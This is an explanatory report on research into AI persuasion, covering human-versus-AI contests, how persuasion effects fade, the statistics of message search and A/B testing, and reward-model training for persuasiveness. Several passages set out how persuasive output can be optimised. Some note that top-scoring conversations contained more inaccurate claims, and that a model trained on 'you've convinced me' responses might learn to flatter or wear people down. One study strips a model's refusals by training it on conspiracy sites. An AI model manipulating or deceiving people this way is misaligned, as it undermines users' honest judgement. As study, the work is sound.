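Listeners also rated the AI higher on all seven methods of encouraging donations that the researchers asked about, although it had instructions to use only one. The biggest difference was in helping people make a definite plan to give. The AI may have used a wider range of techniques than the attitude experiments suggest, or people who had just been generous may have given their partner high marks for everything. The researchers didn't test a slowed-down AI in this experiment, so it can't show whether the extra money came from better persuasion or just more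 of it.

Linch thinks the paper overstates this result, because the donations were fractions of a pound and may be weak evidence about real giving. The firm's record supports this concern, since its canvassers had raised an average of about £36.50 from each real donor, and persuading a stranger to give that much is different from persuading someone to share a bonus they have just received. The experiment does show that AI's lead extends beyond survey answers. It is unknown whether AI would keep that lead when asking for £36.50 or £3,650.

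### How long the effects lasted

In September 2026 the researchers invited all the listeners back. About ten months had passed for most people in the first two experiments, and about five for those in the other two. AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4.

By the follow-up survey, which the researchers hadn't preregistered, AI's lead had shrunk from 5.6 points to 1.5. AI had kept about 15% of its original effect and the humans about 5%, although percentages of such small numbers aren't very reliable. The researchers also gave people from the donation experiment another £1 to share, and found no detectable effect of the earlier conversation on how much they gave.

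In the 2025 experiments, 36% to 42% of the original effect remained one month after people talked with GPT-4o. Together, the two results suggest that most of a single chat's effect disappears within a month and much of the rest within a year, though the models and issues differed.

A remaining shift of 1.9 points from one 14-minute conversation isn't negligible, but it is far weaker than the influence of a charismatic leader whose followers stay loyal for decades, let alone hypnotic persuasion. Such a leader also talks to the same followers repeatedly, and these experiments don't show whether repeated conversations with an AI would maintain the effect or add to it.

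### Typing to strangers

These comparisons all took place in text, between strangers, with listeners who had agreed to pay attention. Tadepalli calls that "easy-mode persuasion", because a real canvasser first has to get people to listen. Having willing listeners may have made both sides' effects larger than they would be elsewhere, but it didn't make the contest unfair, since both sides had them. The human persuaders also lacked the advantage of being someone the listener already knew and trusted.

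The rules also slowed the humans down. They couldn't paste in prepared text, which prevented them from secretly using AI, and they couldn't start typing until their partner had replied. A campaign worker with a folder of ready-made answers would have been faster. The humans' rate of 54 words every 92 seconds is about 35 words a minute, while people speak at around 150.

A debater who spoke for half of a 14-minute conversation would say about 1,050 words, compared with about 320 in the typed version and 1,760 for the AI. If the number of claims rose in proportion to words, and the pattern from the experiments held for speech, the debater would gain about 4 points, which is most of the AI's lead. An AI speaking aloud would also lose much of its speed advantage, because nobody can follow speech at several times the normal rate, though it would still have more facts ready than a person relying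 on memory.

This is only a rough calculation. Speech differs from text in other ways, and Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier studies in which political videos were only slightly more persuasive than text, and attentive, nonjudgmental listening over video did not increase persuasion. Still, a spoken contest would be a much better test of whether AI has persuasive skill that the best humans lack. So far, AI has clearly passed the human ceiling only in typed conversations with strangers.

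## How much searching through more messages can gain

An AI that writes no better than a good human could still end up with a better message through message search, which means writing a great many messages and keeping the one that works best. It could draft a million openings for a speech overnight, while a human speechwriter might draft ten. How much the extra drafts help depends on how widely messages differ in their effects, and especially on how common extreme effects are.

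### The best of many drafts

Suppose an AI's messages shift an audience by 5 points on average, and their true effects follow a bell curve with a standard deviation (s) of 2 points. Suppose also that the AI can tell exactly which message works best. This second assumption is generous, since measuring effects on real people is slow, costly and noisy.

On a bell curve, the share of messages that beat the average by more than t standard deviations shrinks roughly in line with e^(−t²/2). The best of n messages should be near the level that only one in n exceeds. Setting e^(−t²/2) equal to 1/n gives t = √(2 ln n), so:

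best of n ≈ average + s × √(2 ln n)

The formula is a bit too high, especially for small n. The exact average gains are:

| Messages tried | Exact gain over the average | √(2 ln n) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 s | 2.15 s |
| 100 | 2.51 s | 3.03 s |
| 1,000 | 3.24 s | 3.72 s |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 s | 5.26 s |

In the example, the best of 100 messages would shift the audience by about 10 points, and the best of a million by 14.7. Searching through 10,000 times as many messages only about doubles the gain from searching, from 5 points to 9.7. Doubling it again would take several thousand billion billion messages. If persuasion works like this, an AI gets most of the benefit of search from its first few hundred drafts, which a well-funded human team could also write.

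### If the extremes are common

The calculation is very different if effects have a fat-tailed distribution, in which extreme values are much more common than under a bell curve. On a bell curve, messages more than four standard deviations above average are about 700 times rarer than those more than two above. In a typical fat-tailed distribution, the chance of an effect larger than x falls in proportion to 1/xᵃ, where a smaller a means a fatter tail. If a is 3, doubling x makes such an effect only eight times rarer, no matter how large x already is.

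The gain from the best of n messages then grows in proportion to n^(1/a). If a is 3, going from 100 messages to a million multiplies the gain by 10,000^(1/3), or about 21.5, compared with 1.9 under the bell curve.

If the best of 100 gained 5 points, the best of a million would therefore gain 108, which is impossible on a 100-point scale. A fat tail in persuasive effects has to stop somewhere, either at the listener's limit or before it, and so does a bell curve. Neither formula shows where the limit is, but a search would reach it sooner with a fat tail.

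### What campaigns found when they tested their ads

The best evidence on how much real messages differ in how well they persuade comes from American elections. In *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters*, Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues (2024) analysed 146 experiments that Democratic and other left-leaning campaigns ran in 2018 and 2020 through Swayable, a company that tests advertising. The experiments covered 617 video ads and more than 500,000 people. Participants watched either a campaign ad or a public service announcement, for example on texting while driving, and then said how likely they were to vote for the candidate. The researchers had the complete archive, so campaigns couldn't withhold experiments in which their ads failed.

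They also separated real differences between ads from chance differences in who saw each one. The first two rows below are their estimates, in percentage points. The other rows come from applying the bell-curve multiples to those estimates.

| | 2018 races | 2020 races below president | 2020 presidential race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average effect of an ad | 2.27 | 1.18 | 0.85 |
| Spread of true effects (s) | 1.42 | 0.47 | 0.34 |
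| Best of 10 | 4.5 | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| Best of 100 | 5.8 | 2.4 | 1.7 |
| Best of 1,000,000 | 9.2 | 3.5 | 2.5 |

Even the best of a million ads would have shifted the presidential vote by only 2.5 points among people who had just watched it, and Hewitt and colleagues expect effects outside a survey to be much smaller. The figures for 2018 also slightly overstate what search could gain, because some of the spread in ad effects came from differences in candidates and audiences between experiments. Among ads in the same experiment, the spread was 1.26 points.

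Small differences can still gain a campaign many votes. In a simulation based on a typical US Senate race, Hewitt and colleagues assumed that a campaign spends $200 per vote, so $5 million would gain 25,000 votes without testing. They found that testing the ads first would add about 15,200 more. The simulation also assumes that each ad costs $15,000 to make, which limits a campaign to trying a modest number. AI could remove most of that cost, but the table suggests that going from ten ads to a million would only roughly double the effect of the best one.

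The archive doesn't settle whether the tail is thin or fat. The researchers estimated the spread of the effects but didn't test the shape of the extremes. An ad so good that only one in 10,000 matches it would have had about a 6% chance of being among the 617, so the archive could easily have missed ads that rare or rarer. If the tail were fat with a = 3, and the best of 100 presidential ads beat the average by 0.85 points, the best of a million would beat it by about 18 points, enough to turn almost any American election into a landslide.

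It also contains only ads that professionals thought good enough to produce. A system that tried much stranger ideas might write worse messages on average but have a larger s, and doubling s improves the best message as much as writing ten thousand times as many messages.

### Where researchers have found fat tails

Technology companies test thousands of product changes a year, which gives researchers enough data to study the extremes. *A/B Testing with Fat Tails* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2020) showed that the best way to run A/B tests depends on the tail of the distribution of the changes' effects. If the tail is thin, a company should run a few large tests, because most of the value comes from ordinary improvements that small tests can't detect. If it is very fat, the company should try many more ideas in smaller tests, because most of the value comes from a few huge successes that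 even a small test will detect.

An early version, *A/B Testing* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2018), examined about 1,500 experiments on Microsoft's search engine, Bing. It estimated that a, the exponent above, was between 1 and 2, which means a fatter tail than in the example with a = 3. With a in that range, going from 100 ideas to a million would multiply the best result by between 100 and 10,000.

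This shows that fat tails occur when people search for improvements by experiment. But the experiments tested changes to a search engine, and there is no strong reason to expect the same of messages. A new feature can fix something that was broken for every user, while a new sentence has to win over people who may disagree. Fat tails also needn't mean large effects. Mature platforms often look for improvements of a fraction of a percent, so a result a hundred times the usual size can still be modest.

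The message studies that Hewitt and colleagues cite seem to show less extreme variation. In one, 22 messages encouraging flu vaccination all worked, with effects between 1 and 3 points. A bell curve is probably the better assumption for ordinary messages about familiar subjects, but nobody has tested whether it holds for messages far more persuasive than those studied.

### Searches that learn

An AI searching sensibly would look at which drafts worked and write more like them, rather than drawing messages at random. That changes the estimate of how much it can gain by a lot.

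Suppose the AI writes 100 messages, picks the best, writes 100 variations on it, and continues this way for ten rounds, or 1,000 messages in total. If the variations are on average as good as the message they came from, and differ from each other as much as the first batch did, each round adds 2.51 s. The total gain is about 25 s, compared with 3.24 s for the best of 1,000 independent drafts. With the 2018 ads, that would be more than 35 points from a single video, which is hard to believe. One of the assumptions would fail before the gain got that large, probably the one that the variations keep differing as much as the first batch.

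If the spread halves each round, the gains are 2.51 s, then 1.25 s, then 0.63 s, and their total never exceeds about 5 s. Still, 1,000 messages written this way do slightly better than a million independent ones. A search that learns from earlier rounds can therefore need far fewer messages, but its gains still level off if good messages leave less and less to improve.

For each ad in the archive, Hewitt and colleagues had assistants record its tone, messenger, emotional appeals, use of facts and other features that theorists and consultants think matter. They then made 39 comparisons to see whether a feature predicted success consistently from one set of races to another. The only consistent result was that pushier ads made people like the candidate more in both sets of 2020 races, though pushiness didn't reliably predict votes.

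What worked in one election often failed in the next, so an AI couldn't learn one formula for a good political ad and keep using it. It might still learn what works within a single campaign. When the researchers reanalysed other studies that had tested policy ads twice, six months apart, the ads that did better the first time tended to do better the second time. An AI might also notice patterns that a list of features misses, and the assistants often disagreed even about how pushy an ad was.

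### Improving the writer

Developers can also improve the model's average draft instead of searching through more drafts. Raising the average by one s raises the best of 100 by one s too, to 3.51 s above the old average. The old model would need about 2,700 drafts to reach that level.

Better instructions can have a similar effect to training. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, telling the AI to provide facts and evidence added 2.3 points to its persuasive effect without any extra drafts.

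The best-of-n formula describes a search by a writer whose ability stays the same. It doesn't limit how far training could raise the average, so it can't show that AI persuasion as a whole has diminishing returns. The claim that gains from training will also level off needs a separate argument, for instance that listeners are stubborn or that their reactions are hard to learn from.

### Choosing again at every turn

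In a conversation, an AI can search before each reply. Say a conversation has ten turns that contribute equally and independently to its effect, and whole conversations have a spread of s. Each turn then has a spread of s/√10. If the AI drafts ten replies at each turn and sends the best, it gains:

10 × 1.54 × s/√10 ≈ 4.87 s

That matches the best of a million complete conversations, although the AI has written only 100 replies. It needs so few because it can combine a good first reply with a good second one, without waiting for both to appear in the same draft. It can also respond to what the listener has just said, which no script can do. If it looks several turns ahead, as Mowshowitz imagines, it can ask a question that persuades nobody by itself but reveals which argument to use next.

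But the turns in a real conversation aren't independent. A listener who has just accepted three good reasons can be moved less by a fourth, and Hackenburg and colleagues found that extra claims were associated with smaller and smaller gains. The AI also has to choose each reply before seeing how the listener reacts, so it must rely on a simulated audience, which can be wrong. The figure of 4.87 s therefore assumes perfect foresight and other favourable conditions. Still, search in a conversation doesn't follow the best-of-n formula, so sceptics can't dismiss it by citing that formula's slow growth.

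### Choosing which facts to mention

Persuaders often have a fixed stock of facts and must decide which to mention. Wojtowicz (2024) argued in *When and Why is Persuasion Hard?* that this choice is extremely hard in general, even if the speaker knows exactly how the listener reasons.

Imagine someone selling a used car. The buyer considers ten possible histories of the car equally likely. It is reliable in five of them and unreliable in the other five, so the buyer starts out 50% sure that it is reliable. The seller can truthfully mention up to three facts, and each one rules out some of the histories:

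- high mileage rules out reliable histories 1, 2 and 3 and unreliable histories 1 and 2;
- a replaced engine rules out reliable histories 1, 2 and 3 and unreliable histories 3 and 4;
- a single owner rules out reliable history 4 and unreliable histories 1 and 2.

The buyer crosses out the histories that don't fit and doesn't wonder what the seller has left out.

| Facts mentioned | Reliable histories left | Unreliable histories left | Buyer's belief that the car is reliable |
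|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 5 | 50% |
| Mileage | 2 | 3 | 40% |
| Engine | 2 | 3 | 40% |
| Owner | 4 | 3 | 57% |
| Mileage and engine | 2 | 1 | 67% |
| Mileage and owner | 1 | 3 | 25% |
| Engine and owner | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| All three | 1 | 1 | 50% |

High mileage sounds bad, and a replaced engine suggests a breakdown. Together they suggest that the worn part has been replaced. A seller who starts with the best single fact, the one owner, gets to 57%, and adding any other fact lowers that figure. To find the best combination, the seller has to consider two facts that each do harm alone.

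If the buyer will pay once she is 60% sure, it is easy to check whether a proposed selection of facts will work. You cross out the histories those facts rule out, count what remains and compare the result with 60%. Finding a selection that works is harder, because every extra fact doubles the number of possible selections. Three facts allow 8 selections, 30 allow about a billion, and 100 allow more than 10³⁰.

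Clever methods might avoid trying them all, but Wojtowicz proved that choosing the right facts is NP-hard. NP is the class of problems for which a computer can quickly check a proposed solution, and an NP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem in that class. A method that always chose the right facts quickly could therefore be used to solve every problem in NP quickly, including many for which computer scientists have failed to find a fast method after decades of trying. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists, a conjecture known as P ≠ NP.

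Wojtowicz's proof contained a mistake. Grastien (2025), in *Complexity Results of Persuasion*, pointed out that it covered only the case in which the speaker wants to make the listener completely certain. That case is easy, because if any selection of true facts proves the claim, stating all the true facts proves it too. Grastien supplied a new proof for lower levels of certainty, so the theorem still holds.

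The new proof starts from exact cover, a puzzle known to be hard. The task is to decide whether you can choose bundles of goods from a list so that together they supply every item exactly once. Grastien turns each bundle into a fact. For every item in the bundle, mentioning that fact removes one big objection but also one small reason to believe the claim. If two bundles share an item, mentioning both facts removes the same objection but loses two reasons. The speaker reaches the threshold only by removing every objection while losing as few reasons as possible, which means covering each item exactly once. Anyone who could always choose the right facts could therefore solve the puzzle.

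### Whether the theorem limits AI

The theorem applies to every persuader, so unless P = NP, no AI can quickly find the best selection of facts in every case.

It also gives a reason to expect that AI could persuade better than humans. If good selections are hard to find, human persuaders have probably missed many of them, and a computer can try far more. At a million selections a second, it could check every possible selection from 30 facts in about 18 minutes. Because a selection is easy to check, listeners can see at once that it supports the claim, though they would never have put it together themselves. Wojtowicz thinks this helps explain why people can be persuaded even when all the information is public.

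NP-hardness also describes only the worst cases. Wojtowicz gives an example of an easy case, in which the facts are random measurements and the speaker wants the average to look high. The speaker can just report the highest measurements. A computer has little advantage there, because people can already cherry-pick. AI's advantage would come from cases that are too hard for people but still manageable for a computer.

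A persuader doesn't need the best selection of facts, which can be only slightly more persuasive than mentioning them all. In the cases Grastien constructed to prove the problem hard, mentioning every fact brings the listener's belief to exactly 50%, and the best selection always leaves it below 53%. Near-best choices aren't always this easy to find. *Public Bayesian Persuasion* (2020) studied a different problem, in which one speaker sends a public signal to many voters, and concluded that even an approximately optimal way of signalling was hard to compute.

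Wojtowicz also wrote that the computation needed to find a persuasive selection of facts can grow exponentially with the number of facts in the worst case. NP-hardness alone doesn't establish this. For 100 facts, exponential growth of the form 2ⁿ means about 10³⁰ steps. A method that takes n^(log₂ n) steps would still count as slow in theory, but it would take only about 20 trillion steps, which a large computer could perform.

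Computer scientists usually got from "hard" to "exponential" by relying on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the assumption that a basic logic problem called 3-SAT takes exponential time. OpenAI's AI refuted it in October 2026, as the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Wojtowicz's remark about exponential time has therefore lost that support. It could still be true, since Fortnow points out that results derived from the hypothesis don't become false with it. The theorem never depended on the hypothesis, and P versus NP remains open.

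The refutation doesn't give persuaders a faster method either. Szeider (2026) calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the new algorithm tries every possibility on any input small enough to fit in a computer's memory.

Other methods already solve many NP-hard problems well enough in practice. In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Fortnow writes that we are running out of real-world problems that would still need P = NP, apart from breaking codes. Choosing a dozen good facts for a 14-minute conversation is unlikely to need it. Learning how likely the listener considers each possibility and how each fact would change her mind is harder, and the theorem assumes the speaker already knows both.

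## Learning from real people's reactions through A/B testing and training

Writing a million messages helps only if you can tell which one is best. AI might have its biggest advantage here, because it could measure what works where people have to guess. The argument runs as follows:

1. Messages differ in how much they persuade, even when they look equally good.
2. Human persuaders mostly choose by intuition and rarely learn whether they chose well.
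3. An AI that talks with millions of people could run A/B tests, showing different messages to randomly chosen groups and comparing the results.
4. It could then train on those results, so that its next messages would be better from the start.

### How well professionals predict what works

Good evidence supports the second step. Broockman, Kalla and colleagues (2024), in *Political practitioners poorly predict which messages persuade the public*, collected 172 written messages that campaigners had used on 21 issues, such as legalizing marijuana and cancelling student debt. They measured each message's effect in an experiment with about 23,000 people, then asked 1,524 political practitioners and 21,247 members of the public to predict the results.

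Political practitioners and members of the public both did barely better than chance at predicting which messages would persuade. The public overestimated the messages' effects, but after the researchers allowed for this, the practitioners were not meaningfully better. Neither long experience nor expertise in the issue helped. According to Yale University's *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade* (2024), 91% of the practitioners said they were directly involved in developing messages.

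Experts did somewhat better in *Politicizing mask-wearing*, where 1,034 academics, practitioners and laypeople forecast how seven messages would affect Americans' willingness to wear masks. The academics and practitioners were more accurate than the laypeople, but all three groups overestimated the effects.

Poor predictions don't prove that testing would help much. Practitioners may predict poorly because they are bad at spotting the best message, or because the messages' effects are too similar for the choice to matter much. The campaign ads that Hewitt and colleagues studied suggest some of both, since their effects did differ, but typically by about a point or less.

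Persuaders may learn so little from experience because one career contains too few attempts. Suppose a canvasser wants to know whether a new opening line raises the share of people who donate from 10% to 11%. To have a good chance of detecting the difference, she would need about 15,000 conversations with each opening, or 30,000 in total. The canvassers who competed against AI in 2026 had typically held about 10,000 in their careers. A chatbot with a million conversations a day could finish the comparison in less than an hour.

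### What it costs to measure a message

Opinions are harder to measure than donations, because people's answers vary so much. Say answers on a 0 to 100 scale have a standard deviation of 25 points, and a campaign wants to detect a difference of 1 point between two messages. It accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of noticing a real difference. The number of people it needs for each message is:

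2 × 25² × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 1² = 9,800

The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. Testing a thousand messages this way would take about ten million people. At $2.50 per person, the price Hewitt and colleagues got from practitioners, this would cost $25 million.

Smaller differences take far more people to detect, because halving the difference quadruples the number needed. The true effects of the 2020 presidential ads had a standard deviation of 0.34 points. A campaign would need about 85,000 people per ad to detect a difference of that size if answers varied as much as in this example, but the campaigns in the archive used about 700.

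### Why the best result is partly luck

Now suppose the campaign tests a thousand equally persuasive messages on 500 people each. Their average results will still differ by chance, with a standard deviation of 25/√500, or about 1.1 points, so the highest-scoring message will appear to beat the average by about 3.6 points.

Statisticians call this the winner's curse. It also affects messages whose true effects differ, because the one with the best result is probably both better and luckier than average. The table shows what happens if the true effects of a thousand messages follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 point.

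| People per message | Total people | Apparent lead of the winner over the average | Real lead | Cost at $2.50 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100,000 | 8.7 points | 1.2 points | $250,000 |
| 500 | 500,000 | 4.9 points | 2.2 points | $1.25 million |
| 2,000 | 2 million | 3.7 points | 2.8 points | $5 million |
| 10,000 | 10 million | 3.3 points | 3.1 points | $25 million |

A campaign that knew every message's true effect would gain 3.24 points, so testing on half a million people is enough to get two-thirds of the possible gain. Finding a good message therefore takes far fewer people than measuring a thousand messages accurately. But the winning message's measured lead will overstate its true lead, especially in a small test.

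Researchers ran into this problem, or a very similar one, early in the COVID-19 pandemic. In *The effects of short messages encouraging prevention behaviors*, a message appealing to reciprocity at first seemed more persuasive than a standard public health message. When the researchers repeated the test about two weeks later, under nearly identical conditions, they found no significant effect. They suspected the first result was a false positive, although Americans' views of the pandemic might also have hardened in the meantime.

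### Making feedback cheaper

The simplest way for researchers to reduce the cost is to ask people's opinions before the message as well as after it. Much of the variation in the later answers comes from what people already thought, and researchers can use the earlier answers to subtract that part. If the answers before and after have a correlation of 0.8, the remaining standard deviation falls from 25 points to 15, and the campaign needs about 3,500 people per message instead of 9,800.

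Another way is to stop testing bad messages early. The campaign could show each of its thousand messages to 100 people, drop the worse half, and divide the next 100,000 people among the 500 that remain. After ten such rounds, it would have one message left and would have needed a million people instead of ten million. The campaign would have about a 10% chance of dropping the best message in the first round, but others almost as good would probably survive.

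Researchers need even fewer people if they pool results across messages that have something in common. Suppose the thousand messages combine ten openings, ten arguments and ten endings in every possible way. If 100 people see each message, 10,000 people see each opening, which is enough to detect a difference of 1 point between two openings. The whole test needs only 100,000 people. Pooling works only if an opening is about equally good whatever follows it, which is often untrue in real writing.

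People can use all these methods too. Swayable, the company whose archive Hewitt and colleagues analysed, tested ads in 20 of the 36 closest races for the US House of Representatives in 2022, up from 6 of 30 in 2018. It also tested ads in every toss-up Senate race in 2020 and 2022. Hewitt and colleagues calculated that a typical Senate campaign should spend 10% to 13% of its media budget on testing. So the argument that humans rely on intuition no longer holds for rich campaigns. AI's advantage would have to come from testing many more messages or learning more from each result.

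### Training AI on changes of mind

The 2025 study *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* is the best test so far of whether an AI can learn persuasion from people's reactions. In three experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues collected 76,977 responses from 42,357 British adults, who talked with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average.

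The researchers tried two methods of post-training, which means further training after a model has learned language in general. The first was to train models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment.

The second method used 56,283 conversations to train a version of GPT-4o as a reward model, a program that scores possible replies. From the conversation so far, it predicted how far the listener's opinion would move. At each turn, the persuading AI drafted 12 replies, or 20 in the last experiment, and the listener saw only the highest-scoring one.

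That is about 80 conversations per issue, far too few to measure the effect of any single reply, so the reward model had to find patterns that held across thousands of different conversations, much as pooling does with openings and endings.

The table compares these methods with the other changes that the researchers tested.

| Change | Gain in persuasive effect | Effect without it |
|---|---|---|
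| Reward model, with open models | 2.3 points | 7.3 |
| Reward model, with commercial models | 0.6 points | 9.8 |
| Imitating persuasive conversations | 0.3 points (could be chance) | 7.3 |
| Telling the AI to give facts and evidence | 2.3 points | 8.3 |
| GPT-4o of March 2025 instead of August 2024 | 3.5 points | 8.6 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 points (predicted) | 10.6 |
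| Personalization | 0.4 points | 8.5 |

In relative terms, post-training raised persuasiveness by as much as 51%, and better instructions raised it by as much as 27%. The reward model increased the persuasive effect of Llama 3.1-8B, a small open model, from about 6 points to 9, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. In the University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025), Hackenburg said that very small, widely available models can become as persuasive as huge commercial ones. However, the small model relied on a version of GPT-4o to choose its replies.

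The reward model led the open models to make only 1.15 more checkable claims per conversation. The researchers found that each extra claim was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points, so the extra claims would account for only about 0.35 of the 2.3-point gain. Something else about the chosen replies seems to have made them more persuasive. This is some evidence that an AI can learn to choose better words as well as more facts, which the contest with human experts did not show.

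A more mundane explanation is that the reward model mostly filtered out bad replies. Weak models often write something clumsy or irrelevant, and picking the best of 12 drafts avoids that. Commercial models write fewer bad replies, which would explain why they gained so little. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the commercial models' drafts were too similar for choosing among them to help much. They also think a reward model could do better choosing among replies written under different instructions, which theirs never did.

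To estimate what someone could achieve by using every method together, the researchers predicted which combinations of model, instructions, training and personalization would work best. They made each conversation's prediction from data that excluded that conversation, which guards against the winner's curse. In the 500 conversations with the highest predictions, the average effect was 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 across all conditions. Among people who had disagreed at the start, it was 26.1 points.

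### The cost in accuracy

A fact-checking system rated 81% of the AIs' claims in these experiments as more true than false. But in the 500 most persuasive conversations, 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to focus on information, its share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. Using the reward model also reduced accuracy, by about 2 percentage points.

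The false claims don't seem to have caused the extra persuasion. When the researchers told a large Llama model to make things up, it made slightly more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. More likely, the errors arose because a model pushed to produce many facts runs out of accurate ones. A reward model that scores only changes of opinion also doesn't penalize errors that listeners won't notice.

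### Whether larger models are more persuasive

The evidence suggests that making models bigger makes them only modestly more persuasive, so developers may still need feedback from listeners. Bocconi University describes an experiment that Röttger, Tappin, Hackenburg and three colleagues published in March 2025, in which 24 models wrote messages of about 200 words on American policy issues. The models ranged from one with 70 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, to GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. Nearly 26,000 Americans took part.

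An AI-written message moved readers by 5.77 points on average, about as much as one written by a person. The researchers estimated that going from 300 billion parameters to 3 trillion would add less than 1 point. Larger models did better mainly because they more reliably wrote something coherent and on topic. Size made no difference after the researchers adjusted for that, and the best models already wrote coherent messages almost every time.

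Conversation seems to leave more room for improvement. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that AI persuasion in conversation gained about 1.6 points for each tenfold increase in the computing power used for training. Even at that rate, adding 10 points would take about two million times as much computing power. Among the commercial models alone, the gain was 0.3 points and could have been zero, partly because each company trains its models differently.

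These estimates isolate the effect of making a model bigger. Developers also improve their training methods, and the 3.5-point difference between two versions of GPT-4o was larger than the predicted gain from a hundredfold increase in computing power. The models in the 2026 contest moved listeners by 12.9 points without any special training for persuasion. Those results aren't directly comparable, because the conversations were longer and covered different issues.

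### Ads trained on clicks

Companies that can observe people's behaviour can learn from it instead of paying for surveys. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained a model, AdLlama, to write ads. Advertisers on Facebook had often tried several texts with the same picture and audience. The researchers used pairs of these ads to train a reward model to predict which text had attracted more clicks per view. They then trained AdLlama to write text that the reward model scored highly, with a penalty for length because AdLlama tended to write too much.

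In a ten-week test in early 2024, half of 34,849 American advertisers used AdLlama, and the other half used a model that had only learned to imitate good ads. AdLlama raised the share of views that led to a click by 6.7%, from about 3.1% to 3.3%. The margin of error on the 6.7% increase is wide, from about 0.7% to 13%.

Both groups had an AI, and the advertisers decided which suggestions to use, so this result doesn't measure how far AI beats human copywriters. Advertisers with AdLlama also created 18.5% more versions of their ads. Facebook's system favours whichever version performs best, so some of the gain may have come from having more versions to choose from.

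Still, the experiment shows that training on millions of small reactions can improve persuasion outside a survey, at least when the reader only has to click. AdLlama was a small model by today's standards and had only one round of training, on old ads. Jiang and colleagues expect that a system that kept learning from its own ads could do better, because it could try kinds of text nobody had used before.

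### What each stage of training adds

Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, looked at whether an AI keeps getting more persuasive with each successive kind of training. They started with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that refused to help with persuasion, and trained it on conspiracy websites until it complied. Next they trained it to imitate persuasive arguments. Finally, they used pairs of arguments for the same claim to train it to prefer the one that had changed readers' minds more.

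In an experiment with 835 Americans, imitation made the model more persuasive by 0.30 standard deviations. The final stage added only 0.03, which could easily be due to chance.

Hackenburg and colleagues found the reverse. In their experiments, imitation did almost nothing, while learning from differences in effect helped. The models' different starting points may explain this, since a model just trained on conspiracy websites can learn much more from decent arguments than a competent chatbot can. The final stage also reused data from the previous stage, so it added little new information.

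The null result is weak evidence that feedback can no longer make AI more persuasive. With about 175 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a gain of up to about 0.24 standard deviations. The researchers hadn't preregistered it, and they found GPT-4 no more persuasive than a neutral text, which conflicts with much larger experiments.

### Whether there is a good enough signal

Developers have made AI very good at mathematics and programming partly because a computer can check the answers at almost no cost. Sceptics about superpersuasion argue that no similar check exists for changing minds. Practising on people is slow and expensive, and a listener's response is an unreliable guide to which sentence worked. If they are right, AI could keep improving rapidly at other tasks while its social skills lagged behind.

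The signals that are easy to collect measure something other than the intended outcome. Jiang and colleagues used clicks as a proxy for purchases, which were too rare to give a clear signal. Asking people how much they like a message has a similar problem, because, as *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* points out, a more favourable view of a message doesn't necessarily mean a change of attitude.

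The objection is too strong if it means that no usable signal exists. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a working reward model on 56,283 conversations. At $2.50 each, the conversations would cost about $140,000, and a large AI company could easily afford even ten times that. But the resulting gain for commercial models was only 0.6 points, so the objection may be right that good feedback is hard to turn into large improvements. Nobody has published an attempt with a hundred times as much data.

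Chat logs might supply data on real people's reactions. People often discuss politics or personal decisions with chatbots, and some of those conversations end with the user writing something like "you've convinced me". An AI company could search its logs for such statements and train its models to elicit more of them. On the Reddit forum ChangeMyView, users already mark the comments that changed their minds.

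Logs alone would be misleading, because the people who say they have changed their minds may have been easy to convince. The company could solve this by randomly giving users different versions of the model. If one conversation in 1,000 ends with the user saying they are convinced, and a new version raises this rate by a tenth, the company would need about 1.6 million conversations with each version to detect the improvement. A chatbot with hundreds of millions of users could collect that many in a day.

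A harder problem is that "you've convinced me" is an imperfect measure of persuasion. Some people say it to be polite or to end an argument, and a model trained to get that response might learn to flatter people or wear them down. Even an honest answer describes only what the user thinks at that moment. Since most of a single conversation's effect fades within a month, a model trained on immediate reactions may get better at changing people's minds only briefly. To train for lasting changes, the company would have to ask the same people again weeks later, losing much of the speed and low cost that made the logs attractive.

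Models can also become more persuasive without a training signal that measures persuasion. Researchers outside OpenAI don't know what changed between the two versions of GPT-4o, but the newer version's gain in persuasiveness over the older one was larger than the gain any model got from adding the reward model in the same experiment. If OpenAI was only trying to make GPT-4o more useful, the extra persuasiveness was a side effect. The objection would then apply mainly to skills that ordinary training doesn't improve, such as knowing when a particular listener is ready to change her mind.

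## Testing messages on simulated audiences

Testing messages on real people is slow and expensive. If a computer model could predict how people would react to a message, an AI could test drafts on the model without involving real people until the message was finished. Finding the most persuasive words would then be a search problem, as Mowshowitz imagines, and the AI could keep searching for as long as it had computing power.

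Testing messages on simulated audiences works only if people's reactions are predictable from the message and some facts about the listener, and a model has learned to predict them. The model must also stay accurate for the unusual messages that a long search turns up. The evidence on the first two conditions is fairly encouraging, at least for surveys, but the third is much more doubtful.

### How well models predict real experiments

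Researchers usually give a language model a description of a person, such as a 52-year-old Republican woman in Ohio. They show it a message and ask it to answer a survey question as that person would. They repeat this for many imaginary people, with and without the message. The difference between the average answers in the two conditions is the message's predicted effect.

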